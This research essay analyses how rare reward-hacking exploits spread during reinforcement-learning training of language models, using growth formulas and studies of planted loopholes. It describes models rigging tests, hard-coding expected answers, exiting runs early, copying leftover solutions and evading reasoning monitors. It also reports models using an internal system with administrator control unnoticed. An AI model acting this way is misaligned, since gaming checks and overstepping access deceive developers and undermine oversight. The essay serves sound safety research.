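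Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes the traditional model as one defender facing one attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or runs out of methods. Against such an attacker, the defender has to block everything. But there are about two billion internet users, so even if there were two million criminals, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most could not have a dedicated attacker. Applying the model to everyone also leads to the odd conclusion that almost every individual security measure is worthless, because few of them close the last hole and the model gives no value to a defence that leaves one open.

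An attack for money must bring in more on average than it costs, including the cost of finding people worth attacking. Suppose one user in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker breaks even only if one attack in 20 succeeds. He then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. Even a successful theft may not pay, because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves with stolen passwords therefore need accomplices who will move the money on in a form that can't be reversed, and those accomplices are hard to recruit.

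Much of this apparent argument for dilution does not carry over to training. The developer pays for every episode whether or not the model cheats in it, so trying an exploit adds no expense. The model also does not need to search for weak environments, because the training program sends episodes to all of them. Herley says that if attacks were free, the traditional model would apply again. In this respect, a loophole in a training environment is more exposed than an ordinary person's weak password.

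Training differs from the traditional security model because no attacker keeps trying a given environment until something works. Each environment gets only its share of the episodes. In the run of 1,000,000 episodes over 1,000 environments, that share is 1,000, so an exploit with a 0.01% probability per episode has about a 10% chance of turning up in a given environment.

### Where the rule holds in security

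Herley still thinks the traditional model suits high-assurance systems and any target that faces a sufficiently motivated attacker. Another of his papers, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, helps identify such targets. Attackers who spend effort on each victim need victims whose value is both unusually high and visible. An army's list of informers qualifies, but most private email accounts do not.

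Varian's model of an adversary gives a similar answer. The chance of failure depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If effort costs the attacker more, relative to what he stands to gain, than it costs the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter him. If the reverse is true, the attacker keeps pushing and the defender has to put in everything available.

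Single-breach logic also requires the first success to be decisive. Paddy's first success would be, because the army cannot make him forget the names. A bank that can reverse a thief's transfer the next morning can judge its defences by total losses instead. There must also be no independent defence behind the loophole, since another layer would make the loss uncertain.

Best-of-n selection meets the last two conditions whenever someone acts on the chosen answer without checking it. Gradient training meets them only if a single episode has an effect outside the sandbox that the developer cannot undo.

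## Whether a rare exploit stays rare

The dilution case included a run with one faulty environment, in which the model cheated in 0.1% of episodes and earned about one reward for it. That run is harmless only if the hack rate stays at 0.1%, and every rewarded exploit pushes the rate up. How long the exploit takes to become common depends mostly on how often the model produces it at the start.

### A model with two behaviours

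Suppose the model can do only two things in an environment. It can work honestly, which always earns 0 because the task is too hard, or it can use the exploit, which always earns 1. It uses the exploit with probability p. Training adjusts something closer to the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), than to p itself. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about −4.6 when p is 1% and about −6.9 when p is 0.1%.

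The average reward is p, so before any further scaling an exploiting episode has an advantage of 1 − p and an honest one has an advantage of −p. The training program multiplies each advantage by the effect of a small rise in z on the log of that episode's probability, which is 1 − p for the exploit and −p for honest work. The average over many episodes is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or simply p(1 − p). With a learning rate η, each update therefore changes the log-odds by

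plain policy gradient: η × p(1 − p)

A change of one unit in z moves p by about p(1 − p), so the hack rate grows by η × p²(1 − p)² per update, or roughly ηp² while the exploit is rare. One factor of p is there because training seldom gets an exploit to reward. The other is there because the same shift in log-odds moves a small probability by less than a large one. Starting from a baseline rate p₀, the time to a 50% hack rate is

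(1/η) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For small p₀ this is close to 1/(ηp₀), so an exploit ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 in a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so it shrinks as the exploit gets rarer and the division enlarges the push:

with division by the standard deviation: η × √(p(1 − p))

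The time to 50% becomes 2(1 − 2p₀)/(η√(p₀(1 − p₀))), or about 2/(η√p₀) when p₀ is small. An exploit ten times rarer now takes only about three times as long. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this growth law for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*, a study of unreliable graders. Their two behaviours were good and bad solutions, but the equation is the same when the exploit is the winning behaviour.

| Baseline rate | Time to 50%, plain | Time to 50%, divided by standard deviation |
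|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 |

The times are in units of 1/η, so only their ratios are meaningful. Under plain updates, an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013 units to reach 50%, and 905 of them pass before the hack rate reaches 1%. A developer who watches only the hack rate will see little change for about nine tenths of that time, then a rapid rise to 50%.

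When an exploit starts out rarer, the number of episodes it needs to become common grows much more than the number of rewarded successes. In the earlier example, where each rewarded exploit raised the odds by a tenth, a behaviour that started at 0.01% reached 50% after 97 successes and about 110,000 episodes. One that starts at 1% needs 48 successes and about 1,100 episodes. So a low baseline rate mostly delays the rewards, and they will still occur if the run is long enough.

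### When the square root fails

The square-root rule needs large groups, but in practice groups often contain 8 or 16 episodes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the update for any group size. If k of the G episodes earn reward, the size of GRPO's update is exactly √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the rewarded and the unrewarded episodes.

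With a baseline rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, about 99.2% of groups contain no exploit, so the model learns nothing about it from them. Nearly all the rest contain exactly one. The average push is then about ηp√(G − 1), which is again proportional to p rather than √p. By Bay and Yearick's formula, groups of eight give 54% of the large-group push at a rate of 5%, about 26% at 1%, and about 8% at 0.1%. An exploit starting at 0.1% takes about 390 units of time to reach 50%, compared with 63 under the square-root rule.

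Dividing by the standard deviation still speeds up the spread of a rare exploit, but only by a fixed factor. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving out the division shrinks the advantage of a lone success by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight, and by a factor of up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

Bay and Yearick also simulated 150 updates on 6,000 problems, with a separate log-odds parameter for each problem and starting success rates from a real set of maths questions. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. They were studying honest answers, but the same equations apply to a rare exploit if the grader rewards it.

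The exploit spread fastest in the simulation under a method that discarded groups whose rewards were all equal and drew new ones. This took 3.5 times as many episodes. Some developers use this method to avoid wasting updates. In an environment where honest work always fails, every group the filter keeps contains an exploit, so the exploit spreads sooner.

The square root also depends on honest work always failing. If honest attempts instead succeed with probability h, the spread of rewards comes mostly from honest successes and failures, so the standard deviation no longer shrinks as the exploit gets rarer. For a rare exploit, Rad and colleagues' equation then gives a push of about ηp√((1 − h)/h), which is 3ηp if honest work succeeds 10% of the time, ηp at 50% and a third of ηp at 90%. The waiting time for a very rare exploit therefore grows roughly as 1/p under either method. The square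 root applies only where most groups contain an exploit and honest work almost never succeeds.

All these formulas describe averages and assume that p is not zero. A language model gives almost every piece of text some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether the exploit turns up before the run ends.

### Prime Intellect's planted words

Prime Intellect's experiments of May 2026 come closest to a direct test of how the baseline rate affects onset. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 100 updates with 128 episodes in each. They asked it for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. A word is convenient because a program can check for it without having to judge what counts as a hack. They trained separately on each of six words, ranging from one that suits such a story to one unrelated to it.

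| Planted word | Baseline rate | Expected uses in the first batch of 128 | Updates to a 50% hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at update 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Much of the slow start comes from how few times "Tuesday" appears per batch, shown in the third column as the baseline rate times 128. At first about 82% of batches contain no "Tuesday", so most updates don't reinforce the word. When a batch does contain it, the update makes the next appearance only a little more likely. "Midnight", at two uses per batch, gets some reinforcement in almost every update from the beginning.

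The order of the words fits the two-behaviour model, but the times differ less than plain updates would predict. If we scale the plain formula so that "Forgotten" takes its actual 11 updates, "Copper" should take about 218. The square-root formula gives 62, and the actual figure was 45. Prime Intellect's account doesn't specify whether its runs divided by the standard deviation. Its training software's documentation page, *bring your own algorithms*, shows that division as an example of a function users can add themselves. The optimiser, which turns the push into a change of parameters, may also matter. Common optimisers such as Adam scale up small pushes, which would help a rare behaviour.

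Prime Intellect reports that above a baseline of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five updates. The model gives a constant saving per doubling like this if the push on the log-odds does not depend on p. Some methods are designed to come close to this. Prime Intellect's software documentation lists one that divides by the group's average reward, which gives extra weight to rare successes in proportion to 1/p. With this method and large groups, an exploit that starts at 0.01% would need less than twice as long as one that starts at 1%.

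Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening out below 1%. There is very little evidence for this. "Copper" and "Ocean" took almost the same time, but "Tuesday", at half the rate of "Copper", took at least 55 updates longer. The baseline rates are also uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers measured them on 640 stories and saw "Tuesday" in one, "Copper" in two and "Ocean" in three. If so, the true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be anywhere between 0.004% and 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words may be partly luck.

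### Whether there is a floor

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, and that rare ones emerge slowly but still aren't safe. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. "Tuesday" spread from 0.16% of stories to nearly half, which is strong evidence that such a low starting rate offers no lasting protection. But it had not reached 50% when training stopped, and it was rare only compared with the other words. Over the run's 12,800 episodes, the model would have used it about 20 times even if training had never amplified it.

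An exploit with a baseline rate of one in 100,000 would have been much less likely to become common. Its expected number of uses in the same run is 0.13, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ from the security argument gives a 12% chance of at least one use. In the other 88% of runs the model never uses the exploit, so training cannot reinforce it. A single early use would probably not be enough, since the model would still have to produce the exploit again.

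So there is a floor, but it depends on the length of the run, and lies somewhere around one divided by the number of episodes in which the exploit could work. For Prime Intellect's run that is about 0.008%. For a run of 1,000,000 episodes with a loophole in every environment it is 0.0001%, so a behaviour that was rare enough to be safe in a pilot run may not be safe in the full one. The rate may also rise during the run, because training on ordinary tasks may make the model better at finding an exploit that it hardly ever produced before.

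The experiment also favored the exploit by rewarding "Tuesday" in every episode. An exploit that works in only one environment in a thousand has a thousandth as many chances to earn reward, as the next section discusses. Finally, the model could write the planted word by accident, whereas an exploit that requires several correct steps in a row may start at a rate far below 0.16%.

### Competition from the honest task

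Prime Intellect ran a second group of experiments with the word "silver", in which the model also had an honest task. The prompts asked for a short text that followed rules such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of a score for following the rules and a bonus for the hidden word. Across the experiments, the researchers changed only how the rules counted toward the reward, keeping the prompts and the bonus the same.

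| How the rules counted | Score for the rules during training | Updates to a 50% hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| The text had to satisfy every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Satisfying any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

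These times quantify the first section's finding that steady progress on the honest task holds an exploit back, while an impossible or already mastered task gives little protection.

If the training divides rewards by their standard deviation, a tiny bonus for the hidden word can have as much effect as a large one. When every text gets the same score for the rules, only the hidden word makes rewards differ, and the division scales that difference to the same size however small the bonus is. When the scores for the rules vary, they make up most of the standard deviation, and the bonus has little effect.

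The most favourable task roughly doubled the time to onset, from 38 updates to 77, but the exploit still took over within the run. This suggests that a well-chosen honest task only delays the exploit, and a developer has to find it in the meantime. Some attempted repairs backfired. A rule against words containing the letter "v" should have ruled out "silver", but it made the honest score harder to raise, and the hidden word spread more readily.

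Telling the model not to write about metals did not help either. The 1-billion-parameter model took off after 64 updates with no instruction, 41 with the prohibition, and 51 when told it could optimise for any scoring pattern. A model three times as large took off after 66 updates with no instruction and 53 with the prohibition, but did not take off within 100 when given permission. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes words like "silver" more likely, and that small models handle the "not" poorly. The results for permission go in opposite directions for the two models, so some of these differences may be chance.

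Training on the hidden word "Tuesday", which doesn't fit an ancient forest, also changed the rest of the text. Nine other words that the researchers tracked shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, in which a weekday is easier to place. "Copper", which fits easily into a forest story, caused almost no such changes. A rare exploit that forces the model to change the rest of its output may therefore leave traces that a developer can notice without knowing what the exploit is.

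### Why the baseline rate is a poor forecast

With a single loophole and fixed settings, rarer words took longer. Real training runs differ in many other ways, and these differences can outweigh the baseline rate, as Deng and colleagues' results showed in the dilution case. Their *SimHack* study covers 325 training runs on programming problems, with 33 combinations of settings and two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

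One reason is that the baseline rate combines behaviours that are not equally likely to spread during training. In the environments with visible example tests, many of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes. Programs that clearly had the expected answers written into the code were much rarer, but Deng and colleagues report that these eventually dominated training. Ordinary mistakes vary from problem to problem, whereas copying the expected answers is the same method each time, so rewarding it on one problem can make it more likely on the next.

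Onset also depends a good deal on luck. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight configurations ten times with the larger model. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five with the same configuration, they missed by 24% on average. We would expect this from the two-behaviour model when the exploit is rare, because a few early appearances decide how soon the growth starts.

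More episodes per problem generally meant an earlier onset, partly because a larger group is more likely to contain the exploit. A lone exploit also has a larger advantage in a larger group, 7.9 in a group of 64 against 3.9 in a group of 16. But the study measures onset in updates, and an update with 64 episodes per problem uses four times as many episodes as one with 16. For a very rare exploit, the push per update is proportional to √(G − 1) for group size G, so it only about doubles when the group grows fourfold. Measured in episodes, larger groups could delay the exploit.

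The order of the problems had a large effect. Developers often train on easy problems first, and in these runs onset came earlier with that order than with many others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when honest solutions are too scarce to compete with an exploit the model has already found. This agrees with Prime Intellect's result for the impossible task. The learning rate also mattered. At less than half the usual rate, the simulator and the repeated runs gave the same median onset. Runs that never reach 50% are assigned an onset at the last update, so the most likely explanation is that cheating usually did not take over within those runs.

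To forecast onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator without a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It draws a group of imaginary episodes, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and shifts the probabilities for that problem and all the others. The researchers estimated the size of these shifts from ten runs of the small model and then predicted runs of the large one.

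The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of five real runs. (Without the low learning rate setting, where both errors were zero, the figures are about 13% and 27%.) The simulator also ranked the eight settings well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order. It was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the early end of the range, which matters most to a cautious developer.

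The researchers then used the simulator to look for orders of the problems that would delay cheating. They tested four in real training, where cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Before it began, the models were also slightly better at solving problems honestly. This is good evidence that a developer can control the timing of an exploit without closing the loophole. The method needs the same pool of problems, a known exploit and some earlier runs in which that exploit spread, so it is of little use against a loophole that no one has noticed.

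The simulator's estimates also suggest that single problems can have far more influence than their share of the episodes. Deng and colleagues used the fitted simulator to rank the problems by how much a rewarded hack on each one raised the tendency to hack on the others, and the grid-colouring task from the first section ranked highest. If this ranking is right, a rule that treats all rewarded exploits as equal will miss the few that start the spread.

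Other kinds of exploits also emerge at different times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on six flaws that researchers planted in graders that score answers against a list of criteria. Models began exploiting the flaws at substantially different times, which the researchers linked to how closely each flaw was entangled with the task. In experiments described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found some exploits by chance and then used them more often, while other exploits earned reward from the start and became the dominant approach without any search.

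### An exploit that reinforcement learning did not find

*Investigating reward hacking*, a progress report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training runs in which exploits hardly spread. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. In some, a certain comment in the code was enough to pass. In others, the model had to work out that the grader computed the expected answers from data that the submitted program could alter. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

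EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on these problems. It varied the number of attempts, the mixture of loopholes and the training settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were genuine attempts whose bugs the flawed grader missed.

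The group suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and then gave them problems with 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen cheated in fewer than 5%.

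EleutherAI's result can't be due to a general immunity of Qwen models, because Deng and colleagues got widespread cheating in two smaller Qwen models. In each of their problem sets, a single trick worked on every problem, and the model could come across it without understanding the grader. By contrast, each flawed grader in EleutherAI's collection is open to only one kind of exploit, so a rewarded trick is useless on most of the other problems, and many tricks require the model to notice and use a hint. In terms of the two-behaviour model, EleutherAI's exploits had much lower baseline rates and far fewer chances to earn a second reward.

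The null result therefore supports dilution for a varied set of hard exploits, at least over runs that a small research group could afford. The support is weaker for larger models, because an exploit isn't rare to begin with if the model reads the hint, understands it and is willing to use it.

### Seeing the rise before it is visible

A developer can learn little about whether a rare exploit is about to spread by sampling many episodes and looking for it. In a later project, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploits and tracked how often it used ten other kinds. Near the start, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits. For four of the kinds, the researchers saw none in the first three measurements, each with about 4,000 attempts. Zero in 4,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. By the end of training, the model used these four kinds in 44% of attempts.

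The researchers tried to estimate such small rates indirectly. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. The early estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low, because most exploits early in training contained no reasoning about cheating. The model had set out to solve the problem and written code that happened to fool the grader. By a later stage, only 17% of exploits lacked such reasoning.

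The trend in these estimates predicted later hacking much better than their size did. From the first three measurements, the researchers could tell perfectly which of 16 combinations of model and exploit would later exceed a 10% hack rate. They consider the test too easy because most of the combinations that did not exceed 10% involved models that had never trained on exploits. The project also used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it does not show that the same trend would appear when a model discovers an exploit by itself.

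Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early signs in actual reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a grader that ran only some of the tests and had three known holes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the run before the tests failed, or add a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically. A second grader ran all the tests to measure real success but had no influence on training.

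At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model prepared solutions and asked it whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain a pass without a real solution. Two other AI models scored the answers. The model's scores passed a set threshold at about update 27 for judging correctness, 47 for predicting the grader's verdict, and 103 for reasoning about exploits. Sustained cheating, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive measurements, began at about update 164. Most of the other studies use 50%.

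They combined the three answers into one score, the share of prepared cheating solutions for which the model did well on all three. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with a hack rate below 5%, those with a low score had a hack rate of about 5% twenty updates later, while those with a high score had 37%. Checkpoints that were already cheating in 15 to 30% of episodes but had a low score reached only 25%. Checkpoints with similar hack rates can therefore be at very different points on the way to onset.

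The model also came to describe fewer of the prepared cheating solutions as correct, from 82% at update 40 to 14% at update 200. Over the same period, the share it identified as failing the task rose from 11% to 74%. This fits EleutherAI's observation that early exploits look accidental and later ones look deliberate. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for an intention to cheat will therefore probably miss the exploits that start the process.

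Beigi and colleagues then tested whether sound training removes an exploit that has already spread. At about update 180, with the hack rate at 40%, they switched a copy of the model to the grader with the full tests. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 updates and later to 3%, but the score from the questions hardly moved. After 80 updates they switched the copy back to the flawed grader, and its hack rate reached 25% again in 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time.

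Part of that difference is that the second climb started from 3%, with no long search for the first exploits. Even so, the model behaved like a checkpoint just before onset, not like an untrained one. The reason, in the two-behaviour model, is that a sound grader's push against an exploit also weakens as the exploit gets rarer, because there are fewer instances to punish. Under plain updates the hack rate falls only as 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and with division by the standard deviation it falls as 1/t², as Rad and colleagues show. Sound training can make an exploit rare quickly, but it takes very long to return it to the rate it had before anyone rewarded it.

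Beigi and colleagues also closed two of the three holes for some copies of the model. Within 60 updates, these copies had switched to the remaining exploit, which they used in about half to three fifths of episodes, depending on which hole was left. They had learned enough about the grader to find the exploit that still earned reward. In copies trained with random rewards, the score fell back to its starting level and cheating nearly disappeared.

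All of these forecasts have the same weakness as Deng and colleagues' detector: they rely on researchers who planted the loopholes themselves. Beigi and colleagues concede that their known holes may not cover the variety of real reward hacking, and EleutherAI notes that a model can find exploits that no one is monitoring. For such an exploit, the developer can see only a low hack rate, which looks much the same whether onset is twenty updates away or thousands.

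## How many environments one loophole opens

Whether an exploit spreads depends on how rare it is and where it works, because dilution relies on sound environments, where the exploit fails and honest work earns the reward. A developer who finds a loophole could therefore look at its faulty share, how many rewarded exploits it has produced, or its *reach*, the range of environments where the same exploit works. Which of these matters most depends on whether training in the sound environments pushes against the exploit.

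### The dilution threshold

Suppose a model can't tell faulty environments from sound ones, so it uses the exploit with the same probability p in all of them. The exploit earns 1 in a share f of the episodes and 0 in the rest, while honest work earns 1 with probability h everywhere. A model that always exploits averages f, and a model that always works honestly averages h, so exploiting pays when

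f > h

The exploit has to succeed more often than honest work does. That means more than 50% of episodes if honest work succeeds half the time, but only more than 5% if honest work succeeds 5% of the time.

GRPO compares episodes only with others from the same environment, but it leads to the same threshold. In a faulty environment the exploit beats the average honest attempt by 1 − h, and in a sound one it falls short by h. Over the whole run, the exploit's average lead is f(1 − h) − (1 − f)h, which simplifies to f − h. Each plain update therefore changes the log-odds of the exploit by

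η × p(1 − p) × (f − h)

Below the threshold, training makes the exploit rarer whatever its baseline rate. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, f is 10%, so an exploit that the model used indiscriminately would die out if honest work succeeded more than 10% of the time.

Rad and colleagues derived the same kind of tipping point for unreliable graders. In their theory, training improves the model when the grader passes good solutions more often than bad ones, and makes it worse when the reverse is true. The corresponding rates here are h for honest work and f for the exploit. They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors. The model's accuracy on new problems rose on one side of the predicted boundary and fell on the other.

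Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the threshold while the exploit is rare, but it can stop the exploit from taking over completely. If f = 10%, h = 5% and groups are large, the hack rate would climb towards 100% with plain updates but settle at about 18% with the division. As exploits become common in the faulty environments, rewards there vary more, so the division shrinks each exploit's advantage. Rewards in the sound environments are still rare, so their standard deviation is small and each honest success gets a large advantage.

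Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the exploit works only some of the time, or a monitor reduces its reward, f shrinks in proportion. If honest attempts earn partial credit, h becomes their average reward. Under plain updates, honest success can also differ between environments, because only its average matters. The threshold depends on h staying fixed, but h usually rises as the model learns, which makes a given faulty share less dangerous over time. The most important assumption is that the model exploits everywhere or nowhere.

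### Telling the environments apart

If a model uses the exploit only where it works, it earns 1 there instead of h and loses nothing elsewhere. Exploiting then raises its average reward for any share of faulty environments above zero, so there is no threshold.

Real models probably fall between the two extremes. Let κ be the fraction of a change in the exploit's log-odds in one kind of environment that carries over to the other kind. In the faulty environments, training pushes the exploit up in proportion to f(1 − h), while the sound environments push it down in proportion to κ(1 − f)h. An exploit that starts out equally rare in both therefore begins to grow in the faulty environments if

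f/(1 − f) > κ × h/(1 − h)

| Carry-over (κ) | Threshold if honest work succeeds 50% of the time | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distinction) | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 0 (perfect distinction) | none | none | none |

Even when the share of faulty environments is below the threshold, the protection may be temporary. As the model stops using the exploit in sound environments, fewer episodes there discourage it. The exploit can then become more common again in the faulty environments if the model still sometimes uses it there.

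A model can learn which environments are more likely to be faulty without understanding the grader. Suppose 1% of environments are faulty, and some visible sign, such as a leftover file, appears in 90% of the faulty ones and 1% of the sound ones. About 48% of the environments with the sign are then faulty. Attempting the exploit only where the sign appears earns more than honest work if honest work succeeds there less than 48% of the time, whereas attempting it everywhere earns more only if honest work succeeds less than 1% of the time.

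A model can also use difficulty as a sign of when to cheat. If it cheats only when it is stuck, it gives up very little, because its honest success rate on those tasks is close to zero.

### Exploits that cost nothing to try

The threshold also disappears if the model can combine the exploit with an honest attempt. The model then earns a reward with probability h + (1 − h)f, which is more than h for any f above zero. The exploit helps in faulty environments when the honest attempt fails, and otherwise makes no difference. If adding it lowers the average reward by c, for example because it sometimes breaks a working solution, it still raises expected reward overall when f > c/(1 − h). If honest attempts succeed 50% of the time and c is 0.01, the threshold is 2%.

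In the environments where Deng and colleagues let the model supply its own testing function, the model can write its best solution and add a rigged testing function, so that it still gets the reward if the solution is wrong. In environments where ordinary graders ignore such a function, the model would have no reason to leave it out.

The faulty share still matters in these cases because it affects how fast the exploit grows. The plain update for a cost-free exploit is η × p(1 − p) × f(1 − h). With f at 0.1% and h at 50%, the exploit grows 2,000 times more slowly than one that works in every episode while honest work always fails. Starting from a baseline rate of 0.1%, it needs about two million units of time to reach a 50% hack rate, compared with 1,013 in the previous section. A developer can therefore rely on dilution for a rare, cost-free exploit with a tiny faulty share, but only because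 the run ends before the exploit becomes common.

### One task or a shared component

A single bug can have a tiny faulty share or an enormous one, depending on where it is. In a run of 1,000 equally frequent environments:

| Location of the bug | Environments affected | Faulty share | Exploiting everywhere pays if honest success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests for one task | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
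| A template behind 100 tasks | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| The program that runs all the tests | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Counting known bugs would give one for all three rows. If an exploit works everywhere, the model also doesn't have to tell exploitable environments from sound ones, and there are no sound environments where training would discourage it.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes this problem in OpenAI's training of a reasoning model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. On programming tasks, the model found one way to end the run before all the tests had finished and another to make the testing tool skip tests. Training quickly reinforced both exploits, and they came to affect nearly every training environment. Both evidently depended on how the environments ran their tests rather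 than on any particular problem. When OpenAI fixed the bugs behind each exploit, its rate fell sharply, as the threshold predicts when f drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

Exploits that work in so many environments are also easy to notice, since even a small sample of episodes will contain them. The OpenAI researchers spotted the early exit at about the same time as their automated monitor did, and think they would soon have found the skipped tests without it. Narrower exploits caused only small spikes in the monitor's alerts. For example, the model wrote placeholder code in some tasks with weak tests, and in others it recovered the reference solution from leftover compiled files or read the expected values from the test files.

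Exploits like these are still common. Rogero reports that AI agents often cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code or by attacking the tests, and also describes much more elaborate behaviour. OpenAI's models used the internal system mentioned earlier for over two months, first to exchange messages and later with administrator control. The company found out only when the system crashed in July 2026. That system was a shared component too, although it wasn't a grader.

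Developers have recently found flaws at both levels. Besides repairing individual collections of tasks, the *Avalon-M1* team changed the software kit for building environments, the platform that runs the sandboxes and the program that runs the agents. It classified problems by mechanism instead of by environment. Among the public collections it used, one revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the original programmers' fix in the code's version history. Leaks like these probably come from how the collection was assembled, in which case they can affect many tasks at once.

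*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents on mixed tasks, shows that one exploit can work on several different bugs. Its models found leftover solutions in two sets of training environments and two sets of evaluation tasks. On one task they looked up the fix in the code's history, on another they copied the function from a folder of built files, and on a third they took it from a parallel copy of the source code and repaired the errors this caused. A programmer would list these as separate flaws, but a model can exploit them all by searching the workspace for an existing answer. If it finds none, it can still solve the task honestly, so searching loses little reward in sound environments and even a small share of faulty ones can sustain the exploit. The developers removed the histories, built files and spare copies, which is a better response than fixing only the task where they first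 saw the behaviour.

### Many flaws that have nothing in common

Zhang's experiment with leaky tests is at the other extreme. An earlier audit that Zhang cites found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually fails everywhere else, so any single exploit works on a much smaller share of tasks.

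Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and noted which tasks accepted wrong programs. This check took little compute and predicted where the rewarded mistakes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The mistakes stayed on those tasks and did not become more common, even in a continuation with twice as many updates.

Across five runs with the main model, Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, an average of about 560 per run, and confirmed that nearly half contained real errors. Lyu and colleagues' planted replies took hold after between 234 and 804 rewarded episodes. The models and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast suggests that the number of rewarded exploits matters when the rewards go to the same behaviour, and that hundreds of rewards spread across different mistakes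 need not produce an exploit.

### Small shares of cheating in fine-tuning data

The experiments in *Countdown-Code* seem to show that a very small share of bad examples is enough. In its number puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It submits both a solution file and a test file, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything. Training rewards a passing test, while a separate check that doesn't affect training measures whether the answer is right.

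The researchers first trained eight models on these puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and about 1.2% of the solutions (roughly 187) were cheats.

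Some models were now far more vulnerable. Qwen2.5-7B began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero, started exploiting the loophole within 100 updates, and cheated by rewriting the tests in about 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples, which numbered fewer than 200, and repeated the process, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout, and its honest success rate on the puzzles reached about 78%, the highest in the study. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

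The loophole was open in every puzzle, so the faulty share f in the threshold was 100%, not 1.2%. Fine-tuning made the exploit more likely to turn up, and with f at 100% it could then take over. The study therefore shows that a few demonstrations can get a model past the long wait for a rare exploit, but not that a loophole in 1.2% of environments would take over.

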